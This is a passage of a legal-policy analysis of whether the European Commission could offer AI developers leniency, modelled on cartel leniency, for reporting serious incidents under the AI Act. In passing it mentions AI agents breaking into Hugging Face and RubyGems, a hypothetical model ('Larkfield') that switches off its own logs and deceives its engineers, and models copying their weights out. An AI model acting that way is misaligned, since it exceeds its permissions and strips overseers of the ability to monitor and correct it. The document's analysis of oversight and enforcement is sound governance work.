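### What a developer might learn from these cases

The investigations that Bloomberg described concern the Hugging Face intrusion and Anthropic's break-ins, which the companies themselves had reported to the Commission. A developer with an undisclosed incident could easily conclude that reporting it would lead to an investigation. But these were also the gravest known incidents, with identifiable victims, and the Commission might have pursued them just as hard if it had learned of them from the press. No developer is known to have hidden a comparable intrusion and then had it exposed, so there is no case to show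 whether the Commission would treat concealment differently.

Virkkunen told Euractiv in August, however, that the requests did not go to every provider, because the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with some of them. Informal openness may therefore have spared a few companies a formal request, but OpenAI and Anthropic each received one despite having briefed the Commission before their incidents became public.

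It is also unclear why OpenAI reported one incident and not the others. The company may have believed, perhaps correctly, that only the Hugging Face intrusion met the legal test. It may have reported that intrusion because the victim could have exposed it anyway. In the RubyGems case, it may not have known what its agents had done until outsiders said so. Leniency would have made no difference if OpenAI thought it owed no report or did not know the facts. Leniency could have helped only if the company knew that it probably owed a report and feared the consequences of filing one, and there is no public evidence of that.

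The timing limits what these cases can show about the effect of fines. The agents' activity at RubyGems dates from May, and both developers briefed the Commission about the July incidents before its enforcement powers began on 2 August. They already had a duty to report, but the Commission could not yet enforce it. This suggests that a developer will sometimes disclose a serious incident without a threat or a reward, at least when the incident is likely to come out. Developers may behave differently now that disclosure can lead to a fine. Of the decisions described here, only OpenAI's decision not to file a formal report on RubyGems was still being made after the powers began.

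The Scientific Panel of independent experts, which advises the Commission on the Act, told Virkkunen in October that many incidents may go unreported, according to the Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny. The AI Office may still hear about some of them through the whistleblower and complaints tools it has launched, as Mätzler notes. By the previous section's reasoning, a higher chance of discovery makes any given discount more likely to persuade a developer to report.

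### Whether to reward a report that is already due

Cartel members have no general duty to report themselves, so competition authorities offer leniency to get information they could not simply demand. The AI Office, however, can demand a report on a serious incident. Critics of leniency can reasonably say that the Office should punish providers that fail to report, without rewarding those that do. They can add that rewarding late reports would be unfair to companies that report on time and would teach everybody that the deadlines are flexible.

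This argument is sound where the penalty for silence is large and discovery is likely. It is weaker for a provider that has already missed its deadline. Suppose the fine for failing to report an intrusion is €40 million, the chance of discovery is one in four, and there is no collateral exposure (these figures are invented too). The provider would have paid nothing had it reported on time, but a late report would now cost it €40 million. Staying silent has an expected cost of €10 million, so the provider has a financial reason never to report. An 80 percent discount would reduce the cost of a late report to €8 million, making it cheaper than silence.

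The discount only slightly weakens the incentive to meet the deadline. It lowers the expected cost of missing it from €10 million to €8 million, so it would tempt only a provider that stood to gain between €8 million and €10 million from delay, perhaps by launching a product first. Full immunity would be a mistake here because it would reduce that expected cost to zero. The AI Office could also shrink the discount each week, so that a provider that is already late has a reason to report sooner.

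Even a provider that reports on time may need some leniency, because its report can reveal an earlier violation. Suppose an honest root cause analysis would expose the provider to a €100 million fine for neglecting its risk assessment, and the fine for not reporting is still €40 million. With a one-in-four chance of detection, not reporting has an expected cost of €35 million, while reporting costs €100 million, so the duty alone does not give the provider enough reason to report. The Commission could change this by raising the fine for not reporting above €300 million, or by discounting the fine for the neglect by more than 65 percent.

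Critics of leniency would choose the higher fine, which in theory works just as well. But it would punish a missing report three times as heavily as the neglect that caused the incident, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's obligation to respect proportionality. It would also penalise providers that missed a deadline because they were honestly unsure what a vague definition covered. If the Commission offered a discount instead, it would have to give punctual providers at least as large a discount on the underlying violation as late ones, to avoid rewarding delay.

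The Act does not oblige anyone to report near misses as such. Under the Code, as Hennis points out, signatories should consider near misses when they identify risks, and should reassess their safety frameworks if near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. The AI Office learns of near misses mainly when they are connected to a serious incident. Failing to volunteer a near miss is not a violation, so there is no penalty for leniency to reduce. But a provider that discloses one risks the Commission treating it as evidence of poor risk assessment, and leniency could help by capping the fine for poor risk assessment. A promise to ignore the evidence altogether would face Arlen and Kraakman's objection that no company will believe it.

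Leniency is a weak incentive in doubtful cases such as the German website. A provider that thinks it probably owes no report expects little or no penalty for silence, so even small drawbacks to reporting will deter it. The non-admission statement removes some of these drawbacks. The Commission could remove more by promising not to fine a provider for lateness if it reports a doubtful case within, say, a month. The Commission would give up little by doing this, because it would struggle to prove a violation in such cases anyway. Published examples of what counts as a serious incident, including escapes from tests, would probably do more than either measure, because a provider that knows it must report can no longer justify silence as lawful.

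## The European Commission's power to fine model providers and to reduce a fine

Any leniency from the Commission would be a discount on a fine under Article 101 of the AI Act, which lets the Commission decide whether to fine a provider.

### How the Commission reaches a fine

The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. A provider that took proper care and broke a rule anyway pays nothing, so a company that discovers a problem has a reason to act on it at once. If Larkfield had taken sensible precautions against a model that tampers with its logs, the Commission might find no negligence on the day the model switched them off. It would have little difficulty finding intent in the next six weeks, when the managers knew what the model had done and kept using it. (This assumes that the Act covers internal use, which is in dispute.)

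Only one of the four grounds for a fine, infringing the Act's own rules, covers what a provider did before the Commission took an interest. The others concern how the provider treats the Commission, for example by giving it false information. A provider promised leniency only for the original infringement could therefore still be fined if its confession contained mistakes. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 99* reproduces the rules for fines by national authorities, which penalise false information only when a company supplies it "in reply to a request". Article 101 is less clear. It probably has the same limit, because the clause begins with the Commission's requests, but a careful lawyer could not rule out a fine for a voluntary account that turned out to be incomplete. Early accounts are often incomplete, as Anthropic's first scan for incidents was.

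The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure, and has been in force since 10 August 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission may use its investigative powers before it opens proceedings. Before it can impose a fine, it must send its preliminary findings to the provider and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of no more than 50 pages. Because the Commission makes the decision, an AI Office official's reassurance in a compliance dialogue does not determine the fine.

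A provider can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has "unlimited jurisdiction" to cancel, reduce or increase it. This poses little risk to a provider that accepts a discounted fine, since it has no reason to go to court. If it contests the discounted fine anyway, it could lose both the case and the discount.

### What a provider might expect to pay

The Act's €15 million limit on fines applies only to providers with worldwide turnover below €500 million. For larger providers, the maximum is 3 percent of that turnover, which is €900 million in the earlier example.

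Article 101 sets one maximum fine for all four grounds in the European Commission's consolidated text, which includes the amendments of July 2026. Lawfare gives a lower maximum, 1 percent or €7.5 million, for providers that fail to answer information requests or refuse access to a model, but those figures match a provision in Article 99 on false information given to national authorities and to the bodies that certify AI systems. A lower maximum could discourage candour. With a 1 percent tier, a provider with a turnover of €30 billion could refuse to hand over incriminating documents and risk a €300 million fine to avoid a possible €900 million one. Under Article 101, the provider could be fined €900 million for the refusal alone.

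The maximum fine is a poor guide to what a provider would pay. The Commission has not yet fined a model provider, and neither Article 101 nor the implementing regulation contains a method for calculating a fine. In the earlier example, with €150 million of collateral exposure and a one-in-five chance of discovery, full immunity makes disclosure worthwhile only if the provider expects discovery to bring a fine of more than €600 million, two-thirds of the maximum. If it expects a fine of €100 million, disclosure costs it €150 million, compared with an average of €50 million for staying silent.

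Without a method for calculating fines, a percentage discount is also hard to trust. If the Commission promised to halve a fine, the provider could not tell whether officials had doubled the starting figure. A promise of no fine, or of a fine below a stated sum, would avoid this problem.

### Whether coming forward counts

Article 101 lists factors for setting a fine, such as gravity, duration and proportionality, but self-reporting is not among them. Under Article 99 of the Act, by contrast, national authorities must consider how they learned of an infringement, in particular whether the company notified them, and how far it cooperated to remedy the infringement. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 100 Administrative Fines on Union Institutions, Bodies, Offices and Agencies* contains almost the same wording for fines on the EU's own bodies.

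Since July 2026, the Commission has had to consider self-reporting in some of its own cases. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act that month. Rijo (2026) explains in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that the amendment gave the Commission exclusive supervision of AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and of systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 75c* shows that fines over those systems follow Article 99, including its list of factors.

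| Article | Who imposes the fine | Who pays it | Does the law list self-reporting and cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | National authorities | Companies, over AI systems | Yes |
| 100 | European Data Protection Supervisor | EU institutions and agencies | Yes |
| 75c | Commission | Companies, over systems built on their own models or part of very large platforms | Yes, by reference to Article 99 |
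| 101 | Commission | Providers of general-purpose models | No |

This produces some odd results. If a developer sells a chatbot built on its own model and tells the Commission that it failed to mark the chatbot's output as AI-generated, the Commission must take the report into account. No explicit rule requires this when the developer reports that it neglected the model's systemic risks. An EU agency, whose fines are capped at €1.5 million, also has a clearer claim to credit for reporting its own violation than a company that could be fined €900 million.

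Lawmakers may have left self-reporting out of Article 101 on purpose. They included it in the two articles immediately before, and in 2026 they extended the longer list to other fines by the Commission without adding anything similar to Article 101. One possible but weak explanation is that they thought providers of the most advanced models deserved no reward for self-reporting, since those providers must report serious incidents anyway. Providers of high-risk AI systems must also report serious incidents, yet Article 99 gives them credit for coming forward.

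The other reading is that the Commission may consider self-reporting, although Article 101 does not require it to. The article says that the Commission "may" impose a fine, and does not say that the listed factors are the only ones. Proportionality is a broad principle, and it would be hard to justify imposing the same fine on a provider that confessed and one that hid the same violation for two years. Early disclosure can also affect the listed factors by ending an infringement sooner and limiting its consequences. EU competition law offers a precedent. Its main provision on fines mentions only gravity and duration, yet the Commission has granted leniency to cartel members since 1996.

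The permissive reading is stronger, mainly because of that precedent. It would probably allow full immunity as well as a discount. Article 101 requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", but this requirement does not obviously apply when the Commission imposes none. Immunity may therefore be easier to defend than a 99 percent discount, which would leave a fine too small to dissuade anyone.

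For now, a provider that comes forward can hope only for a reduced fine. The law allows the Commission to reduce a fine, which meets one of the four tests of a credible offer, but the Commission has not promised to do so. Whether it could make that promise in a published notice is a separate question.

### Binding commitments and the code of practice

A provider may be able to avoid a fine by offering to change its behaviour. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk revealed by an evaluation, or to restrict or withdraw a model. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers measures against that risk during these talks, the Commission may make the offer binding and declare that there are "no further grounds for action". Lawfare compares this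 to the commitments procedure in EU competition law, which lets companies end an investigation without a formal finding that they broke the law.

Larkfield might find this attractive. It could offer to shut down any model that interferes with monitoring and to let outside experts inspect its logs. The Commission would get better safeguards without a long case, and Larkfield might avoid a fine. But Larkfield would have to reveal its problem before it knew whether the Commission would accept the offer. The procedure also deals with present and future risk, so it does not suit a provider whose main violation was reporting late on a model it has since repaired.

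It is also unclear whether "no further grounds for action" rules out a fine for past conduct. Under Article 101, the Commission must take account of commitments under Article 93(3) when it sets a fine, which suggests that a provider can make binding commitments and still be fined. But lawmakers may have been thinking of a provider that is later fined for a different infringement. A provider could protect itself by asking the Commission to state in its decision that the past conduct would not lead to a fine, but the Commission does not have to agree.

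The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that, when the Commission sets a fine, it may treat commitments a provider has carried out under an approved code of practice as a mitigating factor, "depending on the specific circumstances". The guidelines are not legally binding, but they will guide enforcement, according to the Commission's page about them.

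The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice includes a commitment to report serious incidents, so a signatory that reports on time could argue that it deserves credit under the guidelines. A signatory that reports late has broken that commitment and has a much weaker argument, although it most needs an incentive to disclose. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that X signed only the chapter on safety and security and that Meta has not signed the code. Meta would therefore need another basis for mitigation.

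The guidelines also say that the AI Office "expects proactive reporting" from providers of models with systemic risk, but they do not offer a specific reduction in fines in return. The Commission interprets the duty to report serious incidents as covering serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and cases in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's systems. A provider can still argue that Article 3(49) does not support this interpretation, but it can no longer claim that it did not know the Commission's view.

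### What happens to information that a provider volunteers

The implementing regulation contains no leniency procedure. A provider cannot apply for immunity or reserve its place while it investigates, and the regulation sets no scale of discounts. It also has no settlement procedure, in which a provider would accept the findings in return for a smaller fine. Several of its other rules could still affect a provider's decision whether to disclose.

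The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings if the matter is urgent and it sees a prima facie infringement. A provider's confession could supply evidence of both the urgency and the infringement. Suppose EU customers accounted for a fifth of the €30 billion turnover and all those sales depended on the model. Two months off the market would cost the provider €1 billion in revenue, more than the maximum fine. A promise to waive the fine would not remove this risk, and the Commission could hardly promise to leave a dangerous model on sale. Leniency would therefore work best for providers that have already withdrawn or repaired the model.

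If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings, but it can reopen them. The regulation lists several possible reasons:

- The measures that the Commission requested do not work, or the provider breaks its binding commitments.
- The decision to close the case rested on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.
- The systemic risks of the model change significantly.

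The list is not exhaustive. A provider can avoid some of these outcomes by telling the whole truth and keeping its commitments, but it may not control how a model's risks change once other people find new uses for the model. A closed case is therefore a weak substitute for immunity, although the Commission would still have to show an infringement before imposing a fine.

The rules on access to the file matter most when one company's disclosure helps the Commission build a case against another. Suppose Larkfield warns the Commission about a flaw in a monitoring method, and the Commission uses Larkfield's documents in a case against a rival that ignored the same flaw. Once the rival has received preliminary findings, its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read those documents without redactions. Under the regulation, anyone who voluntarily supplies documents agrees to this access.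 The rival's own staff see only versions from which the Commission has removed business secrets and other confidential information. Everyone who obtains documents this way may use them only in that case or in related proceedings under the AI Act.

These safeguards protect providers fairly well against competitors. But the regulation gives a provider that volunteers documents no more protection than one compelled to hand over the same documents, and it does not stop the Commission from using volunteered documents against the provider.

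### How long a secret remains dangerous

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the conduct or, if the conduct continued, from the day it stopped. Some steps in an investigation restart the five years, including a request for information, a request for access to a model, an invitation to a structured dialogue and the opening of proceedings. The total cannot exceed ten years, not counting any time when the Commission's decision is before the Court.

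Suppose an infringement ended on 1 September 2026. If the Commission did nothing, it could impose a fine until 1 September 2031. A request for information on 1 September 2030 would extend the deadline to 1 September 2035, and further requests could extend it to 1 September 2036 at the latest. A provider that enters a structured dialogue in the hope of making commitments therefore also gives the Commission more time to fine it. (It is unclear whether the general requests of August 2026 restarted the clock for conduct that the Commission did not yet know about.)

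A long limitation period makes silence riskier. If outsiders have a 5 percent chance of discovering a violation each year, they have about a 23 percent chance of discovering it within five years. A one-year limit would give a provider little reason to confess, since it could wait for the period to expire. If failing to file a required report counts as continuing conduct, the five years do not begin until the provider reports, so it cannot escape a fine by waiting.

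### Violations from before August 2026

Many of the incidents that developers might still be hiding took place before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. Whether it can punish them depends partly on when the model reached the market. WSGR Data Advisor notes that the duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released on or after that date, while providers of older models generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A provider that has not met the duties for an older model may therefore have no breach of the Act to disclose yet.

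According to the European Commission's guidelines, the duties for newer models applied even during the year without enforcement. From 2 August 2026, the Commission will enforce them with fines against providers "who are not fully compliant on that date". This clearly includes providers whose violation began earlier and is still going on, such as one that had an inadequate risk assessment in May and has not corrected it by August.

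The guidelines do not address violations that ended before the Commission's power to fine took effect. The Commission could argue that the provider already had the duty, that the Act had announced the fines two years earlier, and that the five-year limit in the implementing regulation has no exception for earlier conduct. The provider would reply that the Commission could not yet impose fines, and that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offence. The Charter refers to criminal offences, but EU courts have also applied the principle to competition fines. The provider probably has the better argument, though no court has ruled on this under the AI Act.

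The intrusion at Hugging Face and the break-ins that Anthropic announced on 30 July all took place before the Commission could impose fines. But the risk assessments and safeguards that failed to prevent them may have remained inadequate afterwards. This could be one reason to treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment, the theory that Bloomberg's sources described. The uncertainty gives a developer with an undisclosed past violation less reason to seek leniency, and almost none if it believes that the Commission cannot fine it for a completed violation.

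The AI Office made one promise about this first year. On a question-and-answer page, the European Commission says the Office will treat signatories of the code as acting in good faith if they do not carry out every commitment immediately, and "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act". On another page, it says only that the Office "will not necessarily" consider such signatories to have broken their commitments. The promise tolerated slow implementation, but it was not leniency, because signatories did not have to disclose anything to benefit. Still, it is an unhelpful precedent for a future promise, because a provider that relied on the first page could have the second cited against it.

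### Whether the Commission has the staff to find violations

In July 2026, the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, a Commission official told Soares. The regulation and compliance team had 34 and the AI safety team had 38. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the new enforcement tasks, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that urged the Commission to use its new powers, said only about 35 people were working on enforcement. That is roughly one for each company that received an information request in August. A Pour Demain report cited by Lawfare recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, more than the whole AI Office has now.

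A small staff makes leniency more useful to the Commission, as Motta and Polo's model implies, but less attractive to providers, because a provider that doubts 35 people will find its violation has less reason to confess. Touzet wants the Office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. This would make discovery more likely where a hidden incident could do the most harm, and might be enough to make a discount attractive to those companies.

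Providers must also judge whether the Commission is willing to fine an American company heavily. The Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition rules for large online platforms. President Trump responded by accusing the EU of "robbing" American companies and warning of "a very big price", according to Soares. The fine is evidence that the Commission will impose penalties close to the €900 million in the example, but the threat of retaliation could make it hesitate next time.

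The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, suggests that it may be slow to start fining model providers. Lawfare reports that the Commission opened cases against several large platforms soon after the Act's rules took effect in 2023, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. If the AI Office follows the same pattern, developers will have to decide whether to disclose incidents well before they know how large a fine to expect.

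## Whether the Commission could bind itself with a published leniency policy

Thirty years ago, the Commission faced a similar gap in competition law. It could fine cartel members, but the law contained no rule on what a confession was worth. It filled the gap by publishing a notice. The argument for doing the same with AI models runs as follows:

1. The Commission has discretion over whether to fine a model provider, and how much.
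2. It had similar discretion over cartel fines and turned it into a leniency policy by publishing a notice, without new legislation.
3. EU courts hold the Commission to notices of this kind.
4. The Commission could therefore publish a leniency notice for model providers, and they could rely on it.

### How the Commission made its first promise

In 1996, the Commission's power to fine cartels came from Regulation No 17 of 1962. The regulation let it fine companies up to 10 percent of their turnover for intentionally or negligently breaking the competition rules, and required it to consider the gravity and duration of the infringement. According to *Setting Fines in Antitrust Cases* (Gentile, Reims and Petrov, 2021), the current power, in Regulation 1/2003, has the same elements and leaves the Commission wide discretion beyond them. Article 101 of the AI Act is similar. It sets a lower maximum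 and lists a few more factors, but still leaves the Commission discretion.

The European Commission acknowledged that its 1996 *Commission Notice on the non-imposition or reduction of fines in cartel cases* would create "legitimate expectations on which enterprises may rely". It justified leniency on the ground that consumers gain more from the discovery of a cartel than from a fine on the company that revealed it. A company could avoid at least 75 percent of its fine, and possibly all of it, if it reported the cartel before an investigation began, was the first to supply decisive evidence, left the cartel, cooperated fully, and had not coerced others or led the scheme. Companies that came forward later or offered less could expect smaller reductions, down to 10 percent.

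Under the first version of the leniency policy, the 1996 notice, a company that met every condition did not know until the Commission's final decision whether it would pay a quarter of the fine or nothing. Stephan notes in *An Empirical Assessment of the 1996 Leniency Notice* that academics criticised the notice for lacking clarity and certainty, although the Commission's own literature called it an "indisputable success".

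The Commission repaired these faults in stages, according to the European Union's *Roundtable on challenges and co-ordination of leniency programmes* (2018), submitted to the OECD. In 2002 it introduced conditional immunity, a written decision early in the case that the company will pay no fine if it meets the conditions. A 2006 notice added protection for companies' statements and a "marker", which holds a company's place at the front of the queue while it gathers evidence. The marker generally lasts a month, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) on Leniency* (2022). The 2006 notice is still in force. Its scale of reductions appears below, with the reductions the Commission had granted by September 2022 under its current fining guidelines.

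| Applicant | Promised reduction | Reductions granted |
|---|---|---|
| First to reveal the cartel, or to supply enough evidence to prove it | 100% | 100% |
| First to add significant evidence afterwards | 30–50% | 74% of applicants received 40–50% |
| Second to do so | 20–30% | 84% received 25–30% |
| Any later applicant | Up to 20% | 94% received 10–20% |

The European Commission's leniency policy did not require legislation. The Commission's *Template pursuant to Section 3 (a) of the ICN Framework* (2026) lists the leniency notice as "non-legislative guidance", alongside its guidelines on fines. The Commission has also followed the policy. It has withdrawn conditional immunity only once, from Deltafina, a tobacco company that told its fellow cartel members about its application before the Commission could inspect them. Recycling Magazine reported that in a 2025 case on car recycling, Mercedes-Benz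 revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of around €35 million.

### What the courts would enforce

The leading judgment is the Court of Justice's *Dansk Rørindustri and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (2005). It concerned a cartel of companies that made insulated pipes for district heating. Some of them had cooperated under the 1996 notice. In January 1998, while their case was pending, the Commission published new guidelines for calculating fines, and that October it used them to fine the companies. Those that had cooperated objected that they had done so expecting the old method to apply.

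The Court held that an authority limits its own discretion when it publishes rules of conduct and announces that it will apply them. If it then departs from them, it risks breaching two general principles of EU law. Equal treatment means it cannot give one company the published discount and refuse it to another in the same position. The protection of legitimate expectations requires it to honour an assurance on which somebody has reasonably relied. Such guidelines are not quite law, and the Court has since accepted that the Commission may depart from them in an individual case, but only for reasons compatible with equal treatment.

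The companies still lost the argument about the method. The Court said that a company relying on the leniency notice can expect a certain percentage off its fine, but not a particular method of calculation or a particular final amount. The Commission may raise the general level of fines whenever its policy requires, and companies should foresee that it might.

The same thing could easily happen to an AI developer, because the Commission has not yet published a method for calculating fines under the AI Act. Suppose a notice promises Larkfield a 50 percent discount on a fine that its lawyers expect to be €100 million. Larkfield confesses, expecting to pay €50 million. The Commission then publishes a method that puts the fine at €300 million before the discount, so Larkfield owes €150 million despite receiving the full percentage it was promised.

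Immunity would avoid this problem, and so would a promise to cap the fine at a stated sum. The Court did not rule on such a cap, because the 1996 notice offered only percentage reductions. But its reasoning depended on what the Commission had published, so an explicit cap would probably bind the Commission too.

Vague assurances in a published leniency policy would not bind the Commission, because the Court held that the legal effect of published rules depends on their content. Under the Commission's existing AI guidelines, commitments in the code of practice "may" count as mitigation, which leaves the Commission free to decide either way.

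The Commission could still replace a leniency notice with a harsher one. Companies have no right to expect a discretionary policy to stay the same, so a developer that had not yet disclosed would lose the old terms. A developer that had already disclosed in reliance on those terms would have a strong claim to keep them. The notice should expressly say that such developers keep the old terms, which would remove most of the doubt about whether later officials would honour them.

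### Rewards for cooperation outside cartels

The leniency notice covers only secret cartels. Since 2016, however, the Commission has also reduced fines for companies that cooperated in other competition cases, where there was no fellow cartel member who might confess first.

The first was Altstoff Recycling Austria (ARA), a waste-management company that had shut competitors out of the Austrian market from 2008 to 2012. The Commission fined it €6 million in September 2016, after a 30 percent reduction worth about €2.6 million. ARA had acknowledged the infringement and proposed a structural remedy (European Commission, 2016). Hogan Lovells' *With a carrot and a stick* describes this as the first reduction in a case on abuse of market power in over a decade.

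The fashion company Guess did more to earn its reduction. During an investigation into its distribution agreements, it told the Commission about a restriction the Commission didn't know of, on the use of its brand name in online advertising. It also supplied evidence and acknowledged the infringements. In December 2018 the Commission halved its fine to about €40 million, according to Mondaq's *European Commission fines clothing company Guess close to 40 million*. Gucci did much the same in 2025, disclosing an infringement unknown to the Commission and paying €119.7 million after a 50 percent reduction. Chloé, which only acknowledged the facts and its infringement, received a 15 percent reduction, according to CDE Almería's *La Comisión impone a las marcas de moda Gucci, Chloé y Loewe*, which also describes Gucci's case.

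These discounts were larger for companies that cooperated earlier. *The new cooperation procedure in EU competition law for non-cartel cases* (ter Heegde, 2019), a presentation by a Commission official speaking for herself, lists nine decisions from 2016 to 2019. The six companies that supplied evidence before the Commission sent its formal objections received 40 or 50 percent. The three that cooperated afterwards received between 10 and 30 percent.

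The procedure also lets a company make its acceptance of liability conditional on a maximum fine. The Commission first gives the company an indication of the fine, and the company then states the most it would accept. This would suit AI developers, because with only a percentage discount they would not know how much they would have to pay. However, the protection would come only after a developer had revealed that it had a problem.

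The decisions are good evidence that the Commission can reward a company for revealing its own infringement without a rule that provides for it, but much weaker evidence that it could persuade a company to reveal an infringement nobody suspected. Guess and Gucci were already under investigation, so each had reason to think the Commission might find the rest by itself. A developer that nobody suspects has much less to gain from a 50 percent discount.

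A developer could not demand the discount that Guess received, because the Court held in *Dansk Rørindustri* that a reduction in one case does not oblige the Commission to grant the same reduction for similar conduct in a later case. Ter Heegde's slides state that companies have no right to the cooperation procedure and that the Commission had not codified it. The Commission would have to publish a rule to bind itself towards AI developers.

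### A developer with nobody to race

The Commission therefore has the legal means to make a binding promise. It is less certain that developers would respond as cartel members do, because a developer such as Larkfield has no co-conspirator who might report first, so it can wait.

If there is only one applicant, a ranking would be pointless, so the notice would have to base the discount on how soon the developer comes forward after discovering the violation. The marker would also have a new purpose: protecting the developer if a journalist or former employee exposes the violation while its engineers are still working out what happened.

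Without a race to confess, a leniency policy depends more on the Commission's own ability to find violations. Even for cartels, the European Union warned that companies might stop confessing if they thought the authorities could not detect cartels by themselves. It responded by opening more cases on its own initiative and setting up an anonymous whistleblower tool. The AI Office also has a whistleblower tool, but it has few staff to open cases.

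Immunity for a lone developer would also be harder to defend in public. In the car recycling case, Mercedes-Benz paid no fine, but other manufacturers, including Ford and Stellantis, did. If the Commission granted Larkfield immunity, nobody would pay a fine. The Commission would need to argue that the information was worth more than the fine, as it did for consumers in 1996. That argument is stronger if other developers can use the information to find the same flaw in their own models, and weaker if the violation was a late report about a model that Larkfield had already retired.

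### Duties less clear than the ban on cartels

A manager who secretly fixes prices with competitors generally knows it is illegal, while a developer may be unsure whether it has broken the AI Act.

The Commission has applied the leniency notice to conduct that was not obviously a cartel, including discussions of the factors behind weekly banana prices and agreements that restricted competition on car emissions technology. In doubtful cases, it lets a lawyer describe the conduct without naming the client or the industry. A company can also make a "hypothetical" application, which lists the evidence it would hand over and identifies only the sector, the countries and the approximate dates. If the evidence listed would qualify for immunity, the company must then identify itself and produce it.

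Anonymous enquiries would work less well for AI because so few companies develop the most advanced models. If a lawyer asked the AI Office about an anonymous client whose coding model had switched off its own logs, officials could probably narrow the client down to a handful of companies and send them all a request for information the next morning. A useful notice would have to promise that the Commission will not open an investigation based on an anonymous enquiry. Developers might doubt that promise, for the reasons Arlen and Kraakman give, but the Commission would find it easier to keep than a promise to ignore a full confession, since officials would know much less.

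Vague duties also make it harder to satisfy the conditions for leniency. In *Dansk Rørindustri*, the Court accepted that a company which had supplied incomplete and partly inaccurate information could not claim a reduction, because it had not shown a genuine spirit of cooperation. That standard is reasonable for a cartel member describing meetings it attended, but a developer explaining why a model deceived its engineers may be wrong in good faith and may have to correct itself more than once.

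### The judges' power over the fine

A Commission notice would not bind the judges if a provider challenged its fine and they set the amount themselves. This is a smaller problem than it may appear, because cartel fines are open to the same kind of review and the cartel leniency programme has operated under it for thirty years. The European Union credits the courts with making that programme more predictable, because applicants can challenge the Commission's assessment if they think their reduction is too small.

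The main danger is to a company that receives a discount for not disputing the facts, then disputes them in court. The 1996 notice warned that the Commission would normally ask the judges to increase such a company's fine. A notice for model providers could contain the same warning, but should leave them free to dispute whether the facts amount to a violation. Otherwise, to get the discount, they would have to give up their best defence before any court has interpreted the Act's main duties.

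### What a notice for model providers would have to state

The table compares the main terms of the cartel programme with terms that might suit AI developers. The figures in the right-hand column are illustrative.

| Term | Cartels | Model providers |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies for the best terms | The first company to reveal the cartel or supply enough evidence to prove it | Any provider that reveals an infringement which the Commission cannot already prove |
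| Marker | Usually one month | One month from the first report, with extensions for technical work |
| Reward for prompt disclosure | Immunity | Immunity, if the provider meets its reporting deadline or, where no report was due, discloses within 30 days of discovery |
| Reward for late disclosure | Up to 50%, depending on rank and evidence | A total fine of no more than 0.1% of worldwide turnover |
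| Duty to stop | Leave the cartel | Withdraw or contain the model and correct the failure |
| Evidence | Do not destroy, falsify or conceal it | The same, including the model's original weights and logs |
| Publicity | Keep the application secret until the Commission sends its objections | Help the AI Office warn other providers about the flaw |
| Exclusions | No immunity for a company that coerced others | No benefit if the infringement led to a death |

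In the earlier example, a provider faces a €100 million fine for neglecting its risk assessment, another €40 million for not reporting, and a one-in-four chance of discovery, so its expected fine for staying silent is €35 million. If its turnover is €30 billion, the ceiling for late disclosure limits the cost of coming forward to €30 million, and disclosing saves it €5 million in expectation. With a 50 percent discount instead, it would pay €70 million if it disclosed, so it would stay silent.

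The Commission could not raise the ceiling much, even to punish longer delays, because at 0.12 percent of turnover disclosure would cost €36 million and silence would again be cheaper. A fixed ceiling also gives the largest reduction to the worst offenders, since a provider that would otherwise pay the maximum of €900 million would save almost 97 percent. This is the main reason for the exclusion in the last row. A death is much easier to establish than bad faith, and is also more likely to come to light without a confession.

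The notice would have to define when an offer of immunity closes. In cartel cases, the best terms depend on what evidence the Commission already holds. The AI Office sent requests for information to more than 30 companies in August 2026. If any such request closed the offer, most large developers would be excluded before the notice existed, so only a request about the particular incident should close it.

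The duty to fix the problem needs the most careful drafting. A company can leave a cartel in a day, but nobody may know how to stop a model from deceiving its developer. If immunity depended on a successful repair, a provider could disclose everything, work hard and still lose it. The notice should require steps that the provider controls: stop using the model outside a contained environment, let independent experts examine it, and resume use only after they have reported. The provider should also keep a copy of the original model, because retraining may destroy evidence, as it would have at Larkfield if the engineers had not kept one.

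The policy would also need a different rule on secrecy. Deltafina lost its immunity because it warned the other members of its cartel. An AI developer should normally warn other developers, since their models may have the same flaw and there is no inspection for the warning to spoil. If attackers could exploit the flaw before anyone has repaired it, the AI Office could instead agree a date for the warning with the developer.

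Finally, a provider would need an early written decision, as cartel applicants have had since 2002. The Commission should issue it, since the Commission imposes the fines. The decision could state that the provider will not lose immunity over an honest mistake in its account if it corrects the mistake promptly.

### Whether the Commission has proposed one

As of early December 2026, the European Commission does not appear to have proposed a leniency notice for model providers. Its *Leniency* page, which describes the current programme, covers only cartels, and the Future of Life Institute's summary of the AI Act's new procedural regulation does not mention leniency.

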